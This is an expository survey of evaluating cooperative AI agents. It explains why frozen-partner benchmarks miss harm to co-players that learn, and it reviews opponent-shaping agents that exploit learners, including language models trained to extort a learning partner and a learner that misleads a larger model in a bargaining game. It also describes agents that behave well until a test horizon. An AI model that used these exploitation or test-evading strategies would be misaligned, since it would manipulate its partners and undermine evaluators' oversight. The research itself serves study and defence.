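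These agents discriminated between their own group and strangers, which the equality measure would miss because it only compares bots with other bots. In one of the clearest cases, described by Trivedi and colleagues, two focal agents remove the only bot and then share the territory. The 2021 appendix would also have excluded this case, because it comes from a resident-mode scenario.

The organisers concluded that several measures of social welfare would have done more to prevent antisocial strategies, and they recommended studying the effect on the bots in future. They had expected trained agents not to exploit the distinction between focal and background players, but had not considered hand-written agents.

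Researchers still do not routinely report the bots' returns. Agapiou and colleagues repeat the 2021 proposal almost word for word, but their own benchmark results are focal returns. The contest's successor used language-model agents in text-based social situations, such as haggling over fruit or deciding whether to go on strike. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) ranks the entries mainly by Elo, a rating method from chess, and its main results do not include a separate return for the background players.

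Smith and colleagues tried to solve the problem by designing most scenarios to reward a focal agent only if it finds gains for both sides. If this works perfectly, a high focal score implies that the co-players benefited too. But Smith and colleagues also included some uncooperative populations and acknowledge that the test scenarios offer many opportunities to exploit irrational behaviour. The co-players' returns would help show how often agents took these opportunities.

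### Looking behind the ranking

The contest results can also be broken down by what each scenario demands. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, started with 16 labels that the organisers had given the scenarios, such as "reciprocity" or "forgiveness". They removed duplicates and labels that did not go with lower scores, which left seven. For each entry, they then estimated an ability θⱼ for each demand j, and a base chance ρ for when a demand is absent:

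factor for demand j = θⱼ if the scenario has the demand, otherwise ρ

predicted score = product of the seven factors

All these numbers lie between 0 and 1. An entry with a base chance of 0.9 and a reciprocity ability of 0.5 has a predicted score of 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, in a scenario with none of the demands. In a scenario that demands only reciprocity, its predicted score is 0.9⁶ × 0.5, or about 0.27. Because the factors are multiplied, strength in one ability cannot fully make up for the lack of another.

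High-scoring entries had clearly higher base chances, so they did especially well when a scenario did not call for cooperation. Some lower-scoring entries were better than some of the leaders at reciprocity and at following conventions. Entries differed little in teaching, forgiveness or coping with time pressure. Tešić and colleagues think it plausible that the leading teams got much of their advantage from scenarios that did not reward cooperation, and that this was true of some trained agents as well as the hand-written winner.

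Ability profiles are more informative than a rank, but some labels apply to only a few scenarios. The model also predicted several entries' scores poorly, so Tešić and colleagues profiled only entries for which it explained more than a quarter of the variation. The abilities are inferred from focal returns, so a high return earned by exploiting bots that reciprocate is scored as skill at reciprocity. The profiles help to explain how a team earned its score, but they do not measure what the bots lost.

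### Why a shared score is harder to read

In Overcooked and Hanabi, all players share one return, so reporting the bots' returns would add no information, and the focal agent cannot gain at its partner's expense. A low score shows that the partner ended up with less, but not whether the cause was harm or poor teamwork. If a Hanabi team scores 8 out of 25, the focal agent may have misread a good hint, its partner may have given a bad one, or both may have followed sensible conventions that did not match. ZSC-Eval's ratio adjusts for a weak partner but does not distinguish between the other causes of a low score.

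A shared score also does not show how the players divide the work. If one cook fetches, cooks and delivers everything while the other stands idle, they get the same return as two cooks who share the work and deliver the same number of dishes. A human partner might well object to this, but researchers would need a questionnaire to find out.

A test with frozen partners can detect obstruction by comparing a trained agent with one that contributes nothing. If the team does worse with the trained agent, that agent is obstructing its partner. Agapiou and colleagues found an example by accident. In one set of Collaborative Cooking scenarios, an agent that acted at random scored higher than any of the trained agents. The bots in these scenarios were competent cooks, and the random agent mostly stayed out of their way, whereas the trained agents interfered.

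This comparison works only if the partner can accomplish something alone. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, neither cook can serve a dish without the other, so the score is already zero with a useless partner, and an obstructive one cannot lower it further.

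## Why does harm through learning not show up in the score?

In a frozen test, evaluators choose the partner policies in advance, and every focal agent meets the same ones. When partners learn, two focal agents that start with identical partners may face quite different ones twenty episodes later. A score based on a common set of frozen partners doesn't measure that difference.

### The argument in symbols

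Write θ for the focal agent's policy, φ for the co-player's parameters, and R(θ, φ) for the co-player's expected return in one episode. The most that a frozen test with K co-players can report about their welfare is R for each of them, or an average:

frozen average = (1/K) × Σₖ R(θ, φₖ)

ZSC-Eval (Wang et al.) defines the goal of zero-shot coordination in this form, as maximizing expected return with partners drawn uniformly from a test set. R is the team's score in Overcooked and Hanabi, and the bot's own return in Melting Pot.

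A naive learner updates φ after each episode t, with step size α:

φₜ₊₁ = φₜ + α × gradient of R(θ, φₜ) with respect to φ

learner's total = Σₜ R(θ, φₜ)

Balaguer and colleagues add up the mechanism's return in the same way. The focal policy affects the learner's total both directly and through φ, so a small change in θ changes the return in episode t at the rate

∂R/∂θ + ∂R/∂φ × dφₜ/dθ

In a frozen test dφₜ/dθ is zero, so the second term vanishes, however much the co-player's return depends on its own policy. (Agents that researchers train to shape learners, such as the language models in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), profit from this second term.)

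The same problem came up in online learning, which studies players who choose repeatedly and learn from their losses. Its usual measure, regret, compares a player's total loss with the loss from some other sequence of actions. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, pointed out that this comparison changes the player's actions but keeps the adversary's reactions to the original ones. In their example, a player that opens with one particular action loses 1 in every later round, whatever it does next, and with any other opening it loses nothing. After the bad opening its regret is still zero, because no single later action would have helped. Arora and colleagues proposed "policy regret", which counts what the other sequence would have lost if the adversary had reacted to it. By that measure, the player's regret grows with every round. *Minimax-Optimal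 Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) also calls the older notion "inadequate for adaptive adversaries".

Regret measures a player's own loss, not harm to others. But a test with frozen partners, like regret, assumes that the other side would have behaved the same way whatever the focal agent had done before.

### An example with two choices

Two players each choose L or R in every round. Each gets 2 if both choose R, 1 if both choose L, and nothing if they differ. The partner chooses R with probability p, independently in each round, so p is its only parameter.

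Focal agent A always plays L. Focal agent B copies the partner's previous choice. (Episodes are long enough to ignore the first round, when B has nothing to copy.) With A, the partner earns 1 whenever it plays L. With B, the players match whenever the partner makes the same choice twice running, which happens with probability p² for R and (1 − p)² for L:

return with A = 1 − p

return with B = 2p² + (1 − p)² = 3p² − 2p + 1

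Suppose the test has one frozen partner, with p = 0.1. The test ranks A above B, because A scores 0.9 and B, which sometimes copies a stray R, scores 0.83.

Now replace the frozen partner with a gradient learner that starts at p = 0.5. With A, the gradient is −1 for every p, so p falls to zero. With B, the gradient is 6p − 2, which is 1 at the starting point and grows as p rises. With a step size of 0.1, the two pairings go as follows:

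| Episode | p with A | Return with A | p with B | Return with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

From then on, the learner earns 1 per round with A and 2 per round with B. Some of this gap already exists in the first episode, before either learner has learned anything. How to separate that part from the rest is a question for later.

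The learner's own record with A shows no sign of harm. Its return rises in every episode, and it ends up playing the best response to A. The loss is visible only when this record is compared with that of the learner that had B. The test also favours A because all its partners have p = 0.1, and by the fifth episode A has turned its learner into that kind of partner.

B is not a good partner for every learner. The gradient with B is positive only when p is above 1/3. A learner that starts below 1/3 goes to L with either partner, and earns less on the way with B than with A.

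### Three causes

The test in the example has too few partners. If the evaluators add a second frozen partner with p = 0.5, the averages become 0.70 for A and 0.79 for B, and the ranking reverses. So far, this is an ordinary sampling problem that more partners solve.

Better sampling of partners does not always help, as focal agents C and D show. C works out the partner's p early in the episode and then plays the best response, which is L if p is below 1/3 and R otherwise. D always plays R, so its return is 2p. Over all values of p from 0 to 1, C averages 1.17 and D averages 1. C does as well as any agent could with each of these partners, so D cannot outscore C on any set of them, however large.

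A learner that starts at p = 0.1 would still be better off with D. C sees a partner that mostly plays L and answers with L, so the learner settles on L and earns 1 per round. With D the gradient is 2, so the learner moves to R and earns 2 per round. The learner earns less with D in the first episodes, starting at 0.2 instead of 0.9, but with a step size of 0.1 its total with D overtakes its total with C in the fifth episode, by 5.0 to 4.9. The frozen test does not show this difference, even when all the returns are known, because it averages them without applying a learning rule.

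A test can detect harm through learning only if the focal agent's actions affect how the partner changes. *Conditional Imitation Learning for Multi-Agent Games* (2022) distinguishes "static" evaluation, in which the partner keeps a fixed strategy, from "online" evaluation, in which its policy may drift. But a partner that drifts on a schedule drifts the same way with A as with B, so dφₜ/dθ is zero. The paper also suggests human partners for online evaluation, because the focal agent's actions influence what people do.

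Nor is it enough for somebody in the test to learn. Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-shot Coordination*, let Hanabi agents continue training with unfamiliar partners and measured their "adaptation regret":

adaptation regret = Σₜ (best-response score − score at time t)

This is a sum along a learning path, as the argument requires, but the path belongs to the focal agent. The partners are pre-trained agents, and the measure shows how quickly the focal agent fits in with them. (Not very quickly: even agents that are good at zero-shot coordination needed millions of interactions.)

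The remaining cause is that many tests clear the focal agent's memory between episodes. Suppose agent E behaves like B for its first ten episodes with a partner and then always plays L. If the evaluators clear its memory after every episode, E always acts as if it were in its first episode and scores the same as B. A learner paired with an E that keeps its memory reaches R in the fourth episode and earns 2 per round through the tenth. In the eleventh it earns nothing, because it plays R and E plays L, and it needs ten more updates to get back to L. A frozen partner that always played R would also earn nothing from the eleventh episode on, and A harms learners without using any memory, so clearing memory is a separate problem from the missing learning rule.

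Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, measured how much this kind of memory matters. They distinguish "history", the record of the current episode, from "context", the record of earlier episodes with the same co-player. Their agent, Shaper, played a learner at matching pennies, a game in which one player wins 1 from the other if their choices match and loses 1 if they differ. When episodes lasted two rounds, Shaper won 0.5 per round with its memory intact and 0 when the researchers cleared it between episodes. When episodes lasted 100 rounds, Shaper won 0.5 per round either way, because a long episode reveals enough about the co-player's current policy.

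Melting Pot episodes are longer still, at about 1,000 steps, so clearing the memory there may hide less than in a short game. But an agent like E, which waits for the eleventh episode, would pass a test with episodes of any length.

In another experiment, Khan and colleagues used the repeated prisoner's dilemma and stopped the co-player's learning after two episodes. Shaper responded by exploiting the co-player's fixed policy, averaging −0.8 per round to the co-player's −2.0. Without memory of earlier episodes, Shaper averaged −1.25 and the co-player −1.75. An agent with this kind of memory can therefore treat a frozen partner differently from one that is still learning. If evaluators keep the memory but freeze the partner, they may measure behaviour that a learner would never meet.

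Some newer tests do keep the memory. *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) introduces an Overcooked agent that plays several episodes with the same partner and stores each one, dropping the oldest when its memory is full. The partners are trained agents with hidden preferences, such as a preference for handling certain objects. A test of this type could expose an agent like E if it ran for enough episodes, but it could not expose C, because the partners do not learn from the agent.

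### What diverse partners can and cannot repair

Much of the recent work on held-out partners aims to make them more varied. In *PopGen*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe many styles of play and turn each description into a program. They trained an agent with these programs and tested it with held-out partners in four environments. It had the highest average reward in all four. In Overcooked, it averaged 31.2 with its worst partner, compared with 11.2 for the best competing method, although its results varied widely between training runs. But Teiletche and colleagues describe their held-out partners as "fixed, scripted agents", and the training partners were frozen too.

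In the formula, diversity adds more values of φₖ to the frozen average. With enough of them, evaluators can find out how the focal agent does with any partner as it currently plays. But they still don't apply a learning rule or give the focal agent a memory of earlier episodes. For example, *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* tests its agent in Overcooked with 12 partners per kitchen, selected from 60 candidates. The agent plays ten episodes with each partner, five in each role. The partners begin the tenth episode with the same policy as the first, whereas a learner would use those episodes to change its play.

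Many test populations include partners at different stages of learning, but they can still miss the policies a partner would pass through while learning with the focal agent. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), which introduced Fictitious Co-Play, tests agents with untrained partners and with self-play agents that vary in training time. Together these partners resemble snapshots of a learner, but the trained ones learned with copies of themselves, not with the focal agent. In the L and R game, two self-play learners that both start at p = 0.5 move towards R, so their snapshots lie between 0.5 and 1. A learner paired with A passes through 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, none of which is among those snapshots.

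Even a set that contained every relevant policy would give the wrong average. A learner's total weights each policy by the number of episodes the learner spends there, and this number depends on the focal agent. The learner with B passes through 0.6 and 0.76 once and then stays at 1, while the learner with A stays at 0. A frozen test has to use the same weights for every focal agent, so its weights can't be right for both A and B.

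### When frozen tests would be enough

Frozen tests can still contain information about learning, because an evaluator can use frozen partners to measure the slope of the return, which is the gradient. In the L and R game, B's return is 0.68 with a partner at p = 0.4 and 0.88 with one at p = 0.6. The difference divided by 0.2 is 1, which is the gradient at p = 0.5. With the whole curve of return against p, the evaluator could compute the learner's path without running a learner.

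This requires the co-player's return for every policy it might adopt as it learns, and a focal agent that does not change between episodes. Agent E fails the second condition, since nothing about the eleventh episode can be inferred from its returns in the first. When both conditions hold, the co-player faces an ordinary single-agent problem in which the focal agent is part of the environment.

For problems of that kind, Harb, Schaul and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Evaluation Networks*, showed how to estimate the curve from a sample of policies. They measured the returns of those policies, trained a network to predict the return of any policy, and then followed the network's gradient with no further interaction. In an environment with two states and two actions, 40 random policies were enough for the predicted gradients to resemble the true ones, except near the edges. The predictions become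 less reliable farther from the sampled policies, so they suggest limiting the number of steps and periodically checking the real return. A learner in Overcooked has far more parameters, and it may well learn a policy unlike that of any test partner.

The evaluator also has to assume a learning rule, and different rules can lead to different outcomes from the same returns. The survey *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) describes a method in which researchers simulate combinations of fixed strategies, put the average payoffs in a table, and use the table to compute how a population would change. A common rule is the replicator equation:

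growth of a strategy's share = share × (its payoff − average payoff)

Suppose every partner in such a population plays with B and sticks to either L or R. Those that play R get 2 and those that play L get 1, so R takes over even if only a few partners start with it. A gradient learner at p = 0.2 goes to L instead. The returns are correct in both calculations, but the table has no entry for a partner that mixes L and R within an episode. Larger tables quickly take much more computation, because the number of combinations is the number of strategies raised to the power of the number of players. Three strategies and three players give 27 combinations, and ten strategies and eight players give 100 million.

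Even the speed of learning can affect whether players end up cooperating. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, derived exact returns and gradients for a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players respond only to each other's last move. They simulated 2,500 gradient learners with random starting strategies. When all of them had a learning rate of 0.2, the population ended in unconditional defection. When the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average, it ended close to generous tit-for-tat, which returns cooperation and sometimes forgives a defection. The slow learners had kept reciprocating long enough for cooperation to be advantageous. All the players learned at once, so the simulations had no fixed focal agent, but they show that the payoffs and the type of learning rule, which were the same in both cases, did not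 determine the outcome by themselves.

Nobody knows a human partner's learning rule or how fast they learn. The evaluator may know both for an artificial partner, but then it is usually simpler to run the learner than to use tests with frozen partners to reconstruct how it would change.

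## How can an agent profit from the way its co-players learn?

A learner's next policy depends on what it has just experienced, so a partner can choose its actions now to influence what the learner does later. This is called opponent shaping, even when the two are partners. Researchers have built several agents that do it, mostly for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. These agents usually raise their own return, but depending on the game, the learner can end up far worse or far better off than it would with another ordinary learner.

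### Predicting the learner's next step

An early shaping agent is LOLA, short for "learning with opponent-learning awareness". Foerster and colleagues built it by adding one term to the naive learner's update. As before, let θ be the focal agent's policy, φ the partner's parameters and R the partner's return, and write V for the focal agent's own return. LOLA assumes that the partner is about to take a naive gradient step of size η:

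predicted change in φ = η × ∂R/∂φ

A naive learner improves V for the current φ. LOLA improves V for the φ that it expects after the partner's step, which is approximately

V + (predicted change in φ) × ∂V/∂φ

Differentiating this with respect to θ gives LOLA's update. With one parameter for each player and a step size of δ, it is

change in θ = δ × (∂V/∂θ + η × ∂V/∂φ × ∂²R/∂θ∂φ)

Without the η term, this is the naive update. The factor ∂V/∂φ measures how much LOLA gains if the partner's policy shifts, and ∂²R/∂θ∂φ measures how much a change in LOLA's own policy would alter the partner's gradient.

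In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the new term is zero because the partner's gradient is −1 whatever LOLA does. LOLA therefore cannot influence what its partner learns, and it learns to defect like any naive learner.

Repeating the game gives LOLA some influence over the learner, because a learner scores more by cooperating if its partner reciprocates enough. If LOLA reciprocates more, the learner has more reason to cooperate, and each time it does, LOLA scores 2 more than if the learner had defected. The new term therefore pushes LOLA towards reciprocity. In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, pairs of LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat and averaged −1.06 per round.

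When LOLA played a naive learner, LOLA averaged −1.28 and the learner averaged −1.54. The learner scored lower than LOLA but much higher than it would have with another naive learner, where the average was −1.99.

LOLA predicts only one learning step ahead, and it needs the partner's parameters or an estimate of them from the partner's actions. It also assumes that the partner is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. Lu and colleagues show that this can lead to very low scores in a version of Chicken where a collision gives each player −100. LOLA tends to head straight so that the other player learns to swerve. When both players did this, they averaged −85.96.

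The same reasoning applies to partners that change something other than their weights. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) derives a general gradient with a direct term and a shaping term. The partner's changing state can be its parameters, as in LOLA, or its beliefs.

### Extortion with a fixed policy

LOLA keeps updating its own policy, but an agent can also profit from a learner without ever changing. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered a family of policies that fix a linear relation between the two players' average payoffs. The extortionate ones enforce

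extortioner's gain = χ × partner's gain

where a player's gain is its average payoff minus what it would get from mutual defection, and χ, the extortion factor, is greater than 1.

With the payoffs used here, mutual defection gives −2, so a player's gain over mutual defection is its payoff plus 2. To enforce a factor of 3, the extortioner can subtract three times the partner's gain from its own after each round and multiply the result by 0.1. It then adds this number to 1 if it has just cooperated, or to 0 if it has just defected, to get its probability of cooperating in the next round.

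| Last round | Extortioner's gain | Partner's gain | Own gain − 3 × partner's | Chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0.8 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | −1 | 2 | −7 | 0.3 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 2 | −1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rule works because the extortioner's rate of cooperation cannot rise or fall forever, so its changes from one round to the next must average zero over a long game. Each expected change is 0.1 times the number in the fourth column, so that number must also average zero over the game. The extortioner's average gain is then three times the partner's, whatever the partner does. Press and Dyson proved this by setting a determinant to zero, which is why these policies are called zero-determinant strategies. Tit-for-tat is the fair one, with a factor of 1.

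The partner can still choose how much there is to share:

| Partner cooperates | Extortioner's average | Partner's average |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −2 | −2 |
| Half the time | −1.36 | −1.79 |
| Always | −0.71 | −1.57 |

An extortioner's partner scores higher the more it cooperates, so a partner that follows its own gradient learns to cooperate. Press and Dyson simulated this with an extortion factor of 5 and ten ways of weighting the learner's steps. The learner ended up cooperating fully in every run, although they did not prove that it always must. They point out that a partner with a theory of mind can instead refuse to cooperate, which lowers both players' scores, in the hope that the extortioner will offer better terms.

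People sometimes give in to extortion. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which people played against computer programs. When the games were long and the subjects knew they faced a computer, the extortionate programs outscored the generous ones. After some learning, people cooperated about as often with either kind.

But extortioners do badly with each other. Each one's gain would have to be several times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012) argues that extortioners' advantage in an evolving population is short-lived, because other strategies evolve to counter them.

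Whether extortion harms the learner depends on the comparison. The learner gets −1.57, which is worse than the −1 it would get with tit-for-tat but better than the −2 it would get with another naive learner. A fixed extortioner also cannot push its partner's long-run average below −2. The two players' gains over −2 have the same sign, and they can't both be negative because the players' payoffs never add up to less than −4. An agent that leaves a learner below −2 must therefore do something that a fixed extortioner doesn't.

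### Treating each episode as one move

M-FOS, short for "model-free opponent shaping", does this by changing its policy while the learner is still adjusting to the last one. Lu and colleagues built it around a larger game, the meta-game, in which one move is a whole episode of the original game:

1. M-FOS observes the policies that both players used in the last episode.
2. It chooses its own policy for the next episode.
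3. The two play that episode, and M-FOS receives its return as the reward for the move.
4. The learner updates its parameters, which gives the next state of the meta-game.

M-FOS treats the learner's update as part of the environment, so it needs no formula for the learning rule and no second derivatives. A standard reinforcement-learning method can train it to maximise its total return over a run of 100 episodes, so it can accept an early loss if the learner's later behaviour makes up for it. In these small games it needs access to the learner's policy, but in a larger game Lu and colleagues gave it only the record of past play.

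In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS averaged −0.51 and the naive learner −2.14. A player's average payoff in this game is −2, minus its own cooperation rate, plus twice its partner's, so the learner must have cooperated in about 95% of rounds and M-FOS in about 40% (the returns weight earlier rounds slightly more).

By the same formula, a player scores below −2 when its partner cooperates less than half as often as it does. The extortioner in the example cooperates in 71% of rounds with a fully cooperative partner. That rate would stay above 50% however large the factor, because at 50% or less the partner would gain nothing by cooperating.

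M-FOS gets below half by following the cycle described earlier. It plays tit-for-tat until the learner cooperates enough, then alternates defection with near-extortion while the learner's updates lag behind. In an episode of defection, a learner that still cooperates 95% of the time gets −2.95 per round. Its next gradient step moves it only part of the way towards defection, and M-FOS's switch to near-extortion then turns the gradient back towards cooperation.

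Lu and colleagues checked this explanation by removing the delay. They gave the partner M-FOS's next policy in advance and let it compute a best response with a thousand gradient steps. Such a partner can always secure at least −2 by defecting. M-FOS then learned a strategy close to zero-determinant extortion and averaged −0.71, the same as the extortioner in the example. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) includes this result in a collection of surprising AI behaviour because human theorists had discovered the strategy only recently.

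LOLA, a more sophisticated learner that models its partner's learning, was also vulnerable and averaged −2.09 with M-FOS. Two M-FOS agents trained together reached −1.01, close to full cooperation, but only because Lu and colleagues first trained them with naive learners and gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents.

The losses looked much larger in the Coin Game, a small grid world with the same payoffs as Melting Pot's Coins. A player who takes a coin of the other player's colour gains 1 point, and the other player loses 2. The learner here was a neural network trained with PPO, a widely used gradient method. It scored −24.62 with M-FOS, which scored 44.26, compared with 4.25 when it played another PPO learner. The learner came to prefer coins of its own colour, so M-FOS changed what it learned.

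But part of this loss may be direct harm. Khan and colleagues found that an experienced agent can reach every coin before a beginner does, which leaves the beginner with nothing to learn from. They recommend checking that a new learner can still learn beside a skilled player that doesn't shape it. In their version of the game, which gave players a different view of the grid, the learner was better off with M-FOS than with another learner.

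### When shaping helps the learner

Khan and colleagues developed Shaper from M-FOS. Shaper uses its memory of the current episode to reciprocate and its memory of earlier episodes to track how its partner is changing. It does both with one network, whereas M-FOS uses one network to play the game and another to guide the first between episodes.

Khan and colleagues compared several shaping agents in three games, including a version of the prisoner's dilemma from Melting Pot. In that game, players walk around a grid collecting Cooperate and Defect coins. When two players interact, the mix of coins each has collected determines how likely it is to cooperate. The table gives the focal agent's score, then the learner's.

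| Focal agent | Prisoner's dilemma (per round) | Melting Pot version (per episode) | Coin Game (per episode) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shaper** | −0.1, −2.8 | 22.44, 21.49 | 4.63, −3.35 |
| **M-FOS** | −0.6, −2.3 | 15.49, 23.88 | 3.13, 2.27 |
| **Good Shepherd (no memory across episodes)** | −1.0, −1.3 | 16.16, 24.35 | 5.44, −4.17 |
| **Another ordinary learner** | −2.0, −2.0 | 5.56, 5.56 | 0.47, 0.26 |

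All three shaping agents scored higher than an ordinary learner in every game, but their effect on the learner depended heavily on the game. In the plain prisoner's dilemma, Shaper exploited the learner even more than M-FOS did. Its scores imply that the learner cooperated in nearly every round, while Shaper cooperated in about one in ten. In the Melting Pot version, the learner scored about four times as much with any of the shaping agents as with another learner.

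Shaper achieved the Melting Pot result by first picking up almost all the coins, especially the Defect coins, for 20 episodes. This left the learner with mostly Cooperate coins. It earned some reward from using them, and so learned to collect more. By the end, Cooperate coins made up about 60% of the learner's collection and 40% of Shaper's, compared with 10% for two ordinary learners. Both agents gained, although Shaper cooperated less. An evaluator who watched only the early episodes would probably have mistaken Shaper's behaviour for obstruction.

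Shaper's own weights stayed fixed in all these tests, so it shaped the learner through memory alone. Memory also let it stop shaping when the co-player stopped learning. In the trial where this happened after two episodes, Shaper defected against partners that had become defectors and exploited the cooperative ones. Good Shepherd, which has no memory, could not make this switch.

### More than two players

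With several learners, a shaping agent can raise the group's total return while some members lose. In *Leading the Pack*, Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023) placed Shaper agents in groups of three to five players. A single Shaper exploited its co-players in all the three-player games but had mixed success in larger groups. It was least successful in games where cooperation is rewarded only if a majority cooperates, such as the stag hunt.

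In the game Snowdrift, everyone benefits if at least one player shovels the snow, and the players who shovel split the work. Adding more Shapers raised the group's total welfare because the Shapers coordinated on which naive learner would shovel. A report of total welfare would show this as an improvement, although the learner that shovels bears the burden. In the prisoner's dilemma, total welfare was highest when about a third of the players were Shapers, and it fell when they were the majority because they exploited the remaining learners too heavily.

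### Shaping from ordinary experience

An agent can now shape a learner using only what any player normally sees. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network called DUOS to serve as a learning rule. After each match of 20 rounds, DUOS uses the agent's own record of play and its payoff table to update the agent's policy, without access to the partner's parameters, payoffs or learning rule. Lee and colleagues trained it to maximise the agent's return over 100 matches, mostly with naive learners and copies of itself as partners.

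DUOS and a naive learner played a prisoner's dilemma in which each player scores 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector scores 5 and its partner 0. Both began by cooperating about half the time. After 50 matches, the learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. At those rates the learner scores about 0.6 per round, less than the 1 it could guarantee by always defecting. When DUOS played a copy of itself, both cooperated in 99.8% of the final rounds.

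Lee and colleagues then repeated the pairings with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the first match, and the learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. In the original pairings, the learner had acquired the habit of cooperating from the sequence of policies before the final one, which exploits that habit but does not produce it. Testing a saved copy of such an agent would therefore miss most of what it does to learners, even if the test partners were learning.

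Lee and colleagues also ran a tournament in five games, and DUOS had the best average score, ahead of Shaper, M-FOS and naive learners. It did not shape its partners in every game. In the Coin Game, its rule was almost the same as an ordinary gradient update.

### Language models

The experiments described so far used small networks or tables of probabilities, but similar methods work on language models whose weights change during play. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* describes training two copies of Gemma 2, a model with about two billion parameters, with PPO, updating only a small set of added weights (LoRA adapters). One copy, the learner, updated after every episode of 20 rounds. The other, the shaping model, updated after five episodes, so it could take the learner's updates into account, and its prompt included a running count of past outcomes. Each move was a single token, such as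 "C" or "D".

After training, each pair played 100 games, with these average scores per round:

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaping model | Its learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| **Matching pennies** | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| **Chicken** | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| **Stag hunt** | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| **Prisoner's dilemma, with a bonus to the shaping model for mutual cooperation** | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

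In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner ended up with almost nothing, although constant defection would have earned it at least as much as two ordinary learners each get when they play each other. The shaping model first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while to keep the learner cooperating, and finally reduced it gradually. A learner that nearly always cooperates seldom tries defecting, which may be why this one didn't discover that defection had become the better choice. The result was much the same whether the learner started with a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of cooperating.

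The loss in Chicken is less clear. Two ordinary learners average 2 because one ends up swerving and gets about 1, while the other goes straight and gets about 3. The shaping model caused the learner to always be the one to swerve, which would otherwise have happened about half the time.

In the stag hunt the learner's score tripled. Most pairs of ordinary learners had settled for the safer but smaller reward of hunting hares, and the shaping model led its partner to hunt stags instead. The learner also gained in the prisoner's dilemma with the bonus. The same training method therefore produced the worst and the best outcomes for the learner, depending on what the shaping model stood to gain. (Language models may be open to this even without weight updates: Weis and colleagues found that agents that adapt in context are vulnerable to extortion.)

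Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tried to get the benefits without the exploitation. They used a method called Advantage Alignment, which changes how strongly training reinforces each action. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out for a player than that player's average. Ordinary training reinforces an action according to the agent's own advantage. Advantage Alignment instead uses

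own advantage + β × γ × (discounted sum of own past advantages) × partner's advantage

where β sets the strength of the new term. If the game has been going well for the agent, the sum is positive and the method also reinforces actions that help the partner. If it has been going badly, the sum is negative and the method reinforces actions that hurt the partner. This amounts to reciprocity, and unlike LOLA it requires no second derivatives. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version for larger groups, with one such term for every co-player.

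Piche and colleagues tested Advantage Alignment on a bargaining game in which two players exchange messages and then divide ten coins. In each round, the coins are worth 10 points apiece to one player and 1 to the other, depending on a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Both do best over time if they tell each other the truth and give the coins to whoever values them more. Models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning averaged 27.5 points per round with each other because both claimed everything, while models trained with Advantage Alignment averaged 41.6.

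They then froze one model and let its partner learn, which reverses the roles in the usual benchmark. When the frozen model was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model from OpenAI set to reason only briefly, the learner learned to exploit it. For example, the learner claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and the larger model accepted this. When the frozen model had been trained with Advantage Alignment, the learner found no way to exploit it and learned to cooperate instead. This training is not yet dependable. Two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, and a different base model trained with the same settings began to produce malformed outputs.

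## How much can a learner lose, and can a better learning rule protect it?

Researchers trained most of the shaping agents above with particular learners. Game theorists have asked more generally how much an agent can gain if it knows its co-player's payoffs and exact learning rule. They call this focal agent the optimizer, and it plays the same one-round game with the learner T times. An optimizer can exploit some of the most widely used learning rules, while stricter rules are harder to exploit. But most of the theorems concern the optimizer's gain, which can be very different from the learner's loss.

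### Regret and the Stackelberg value

Regret, in its usual form, compares the learner with the best single action it could have played throughout, against the same moves by the optimizer:

regret = total of the best single action − learner's total

A no-regret learner is one whose regret per round shrinks towards zero as T grows, whatever the other player does. Its average payoff cannot fall much below what it could guarantee itself without learning, because some single action would always have averaged at least that much against the optimizer's actual moves.

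Swap regret is a stricter measure. It groups the rounds by the action that the learner played, finds the best replacement for each group, and adds up the gains:

swap regret = Σ over actions b of (best total on the rounds where the learner played b − its actual total there)

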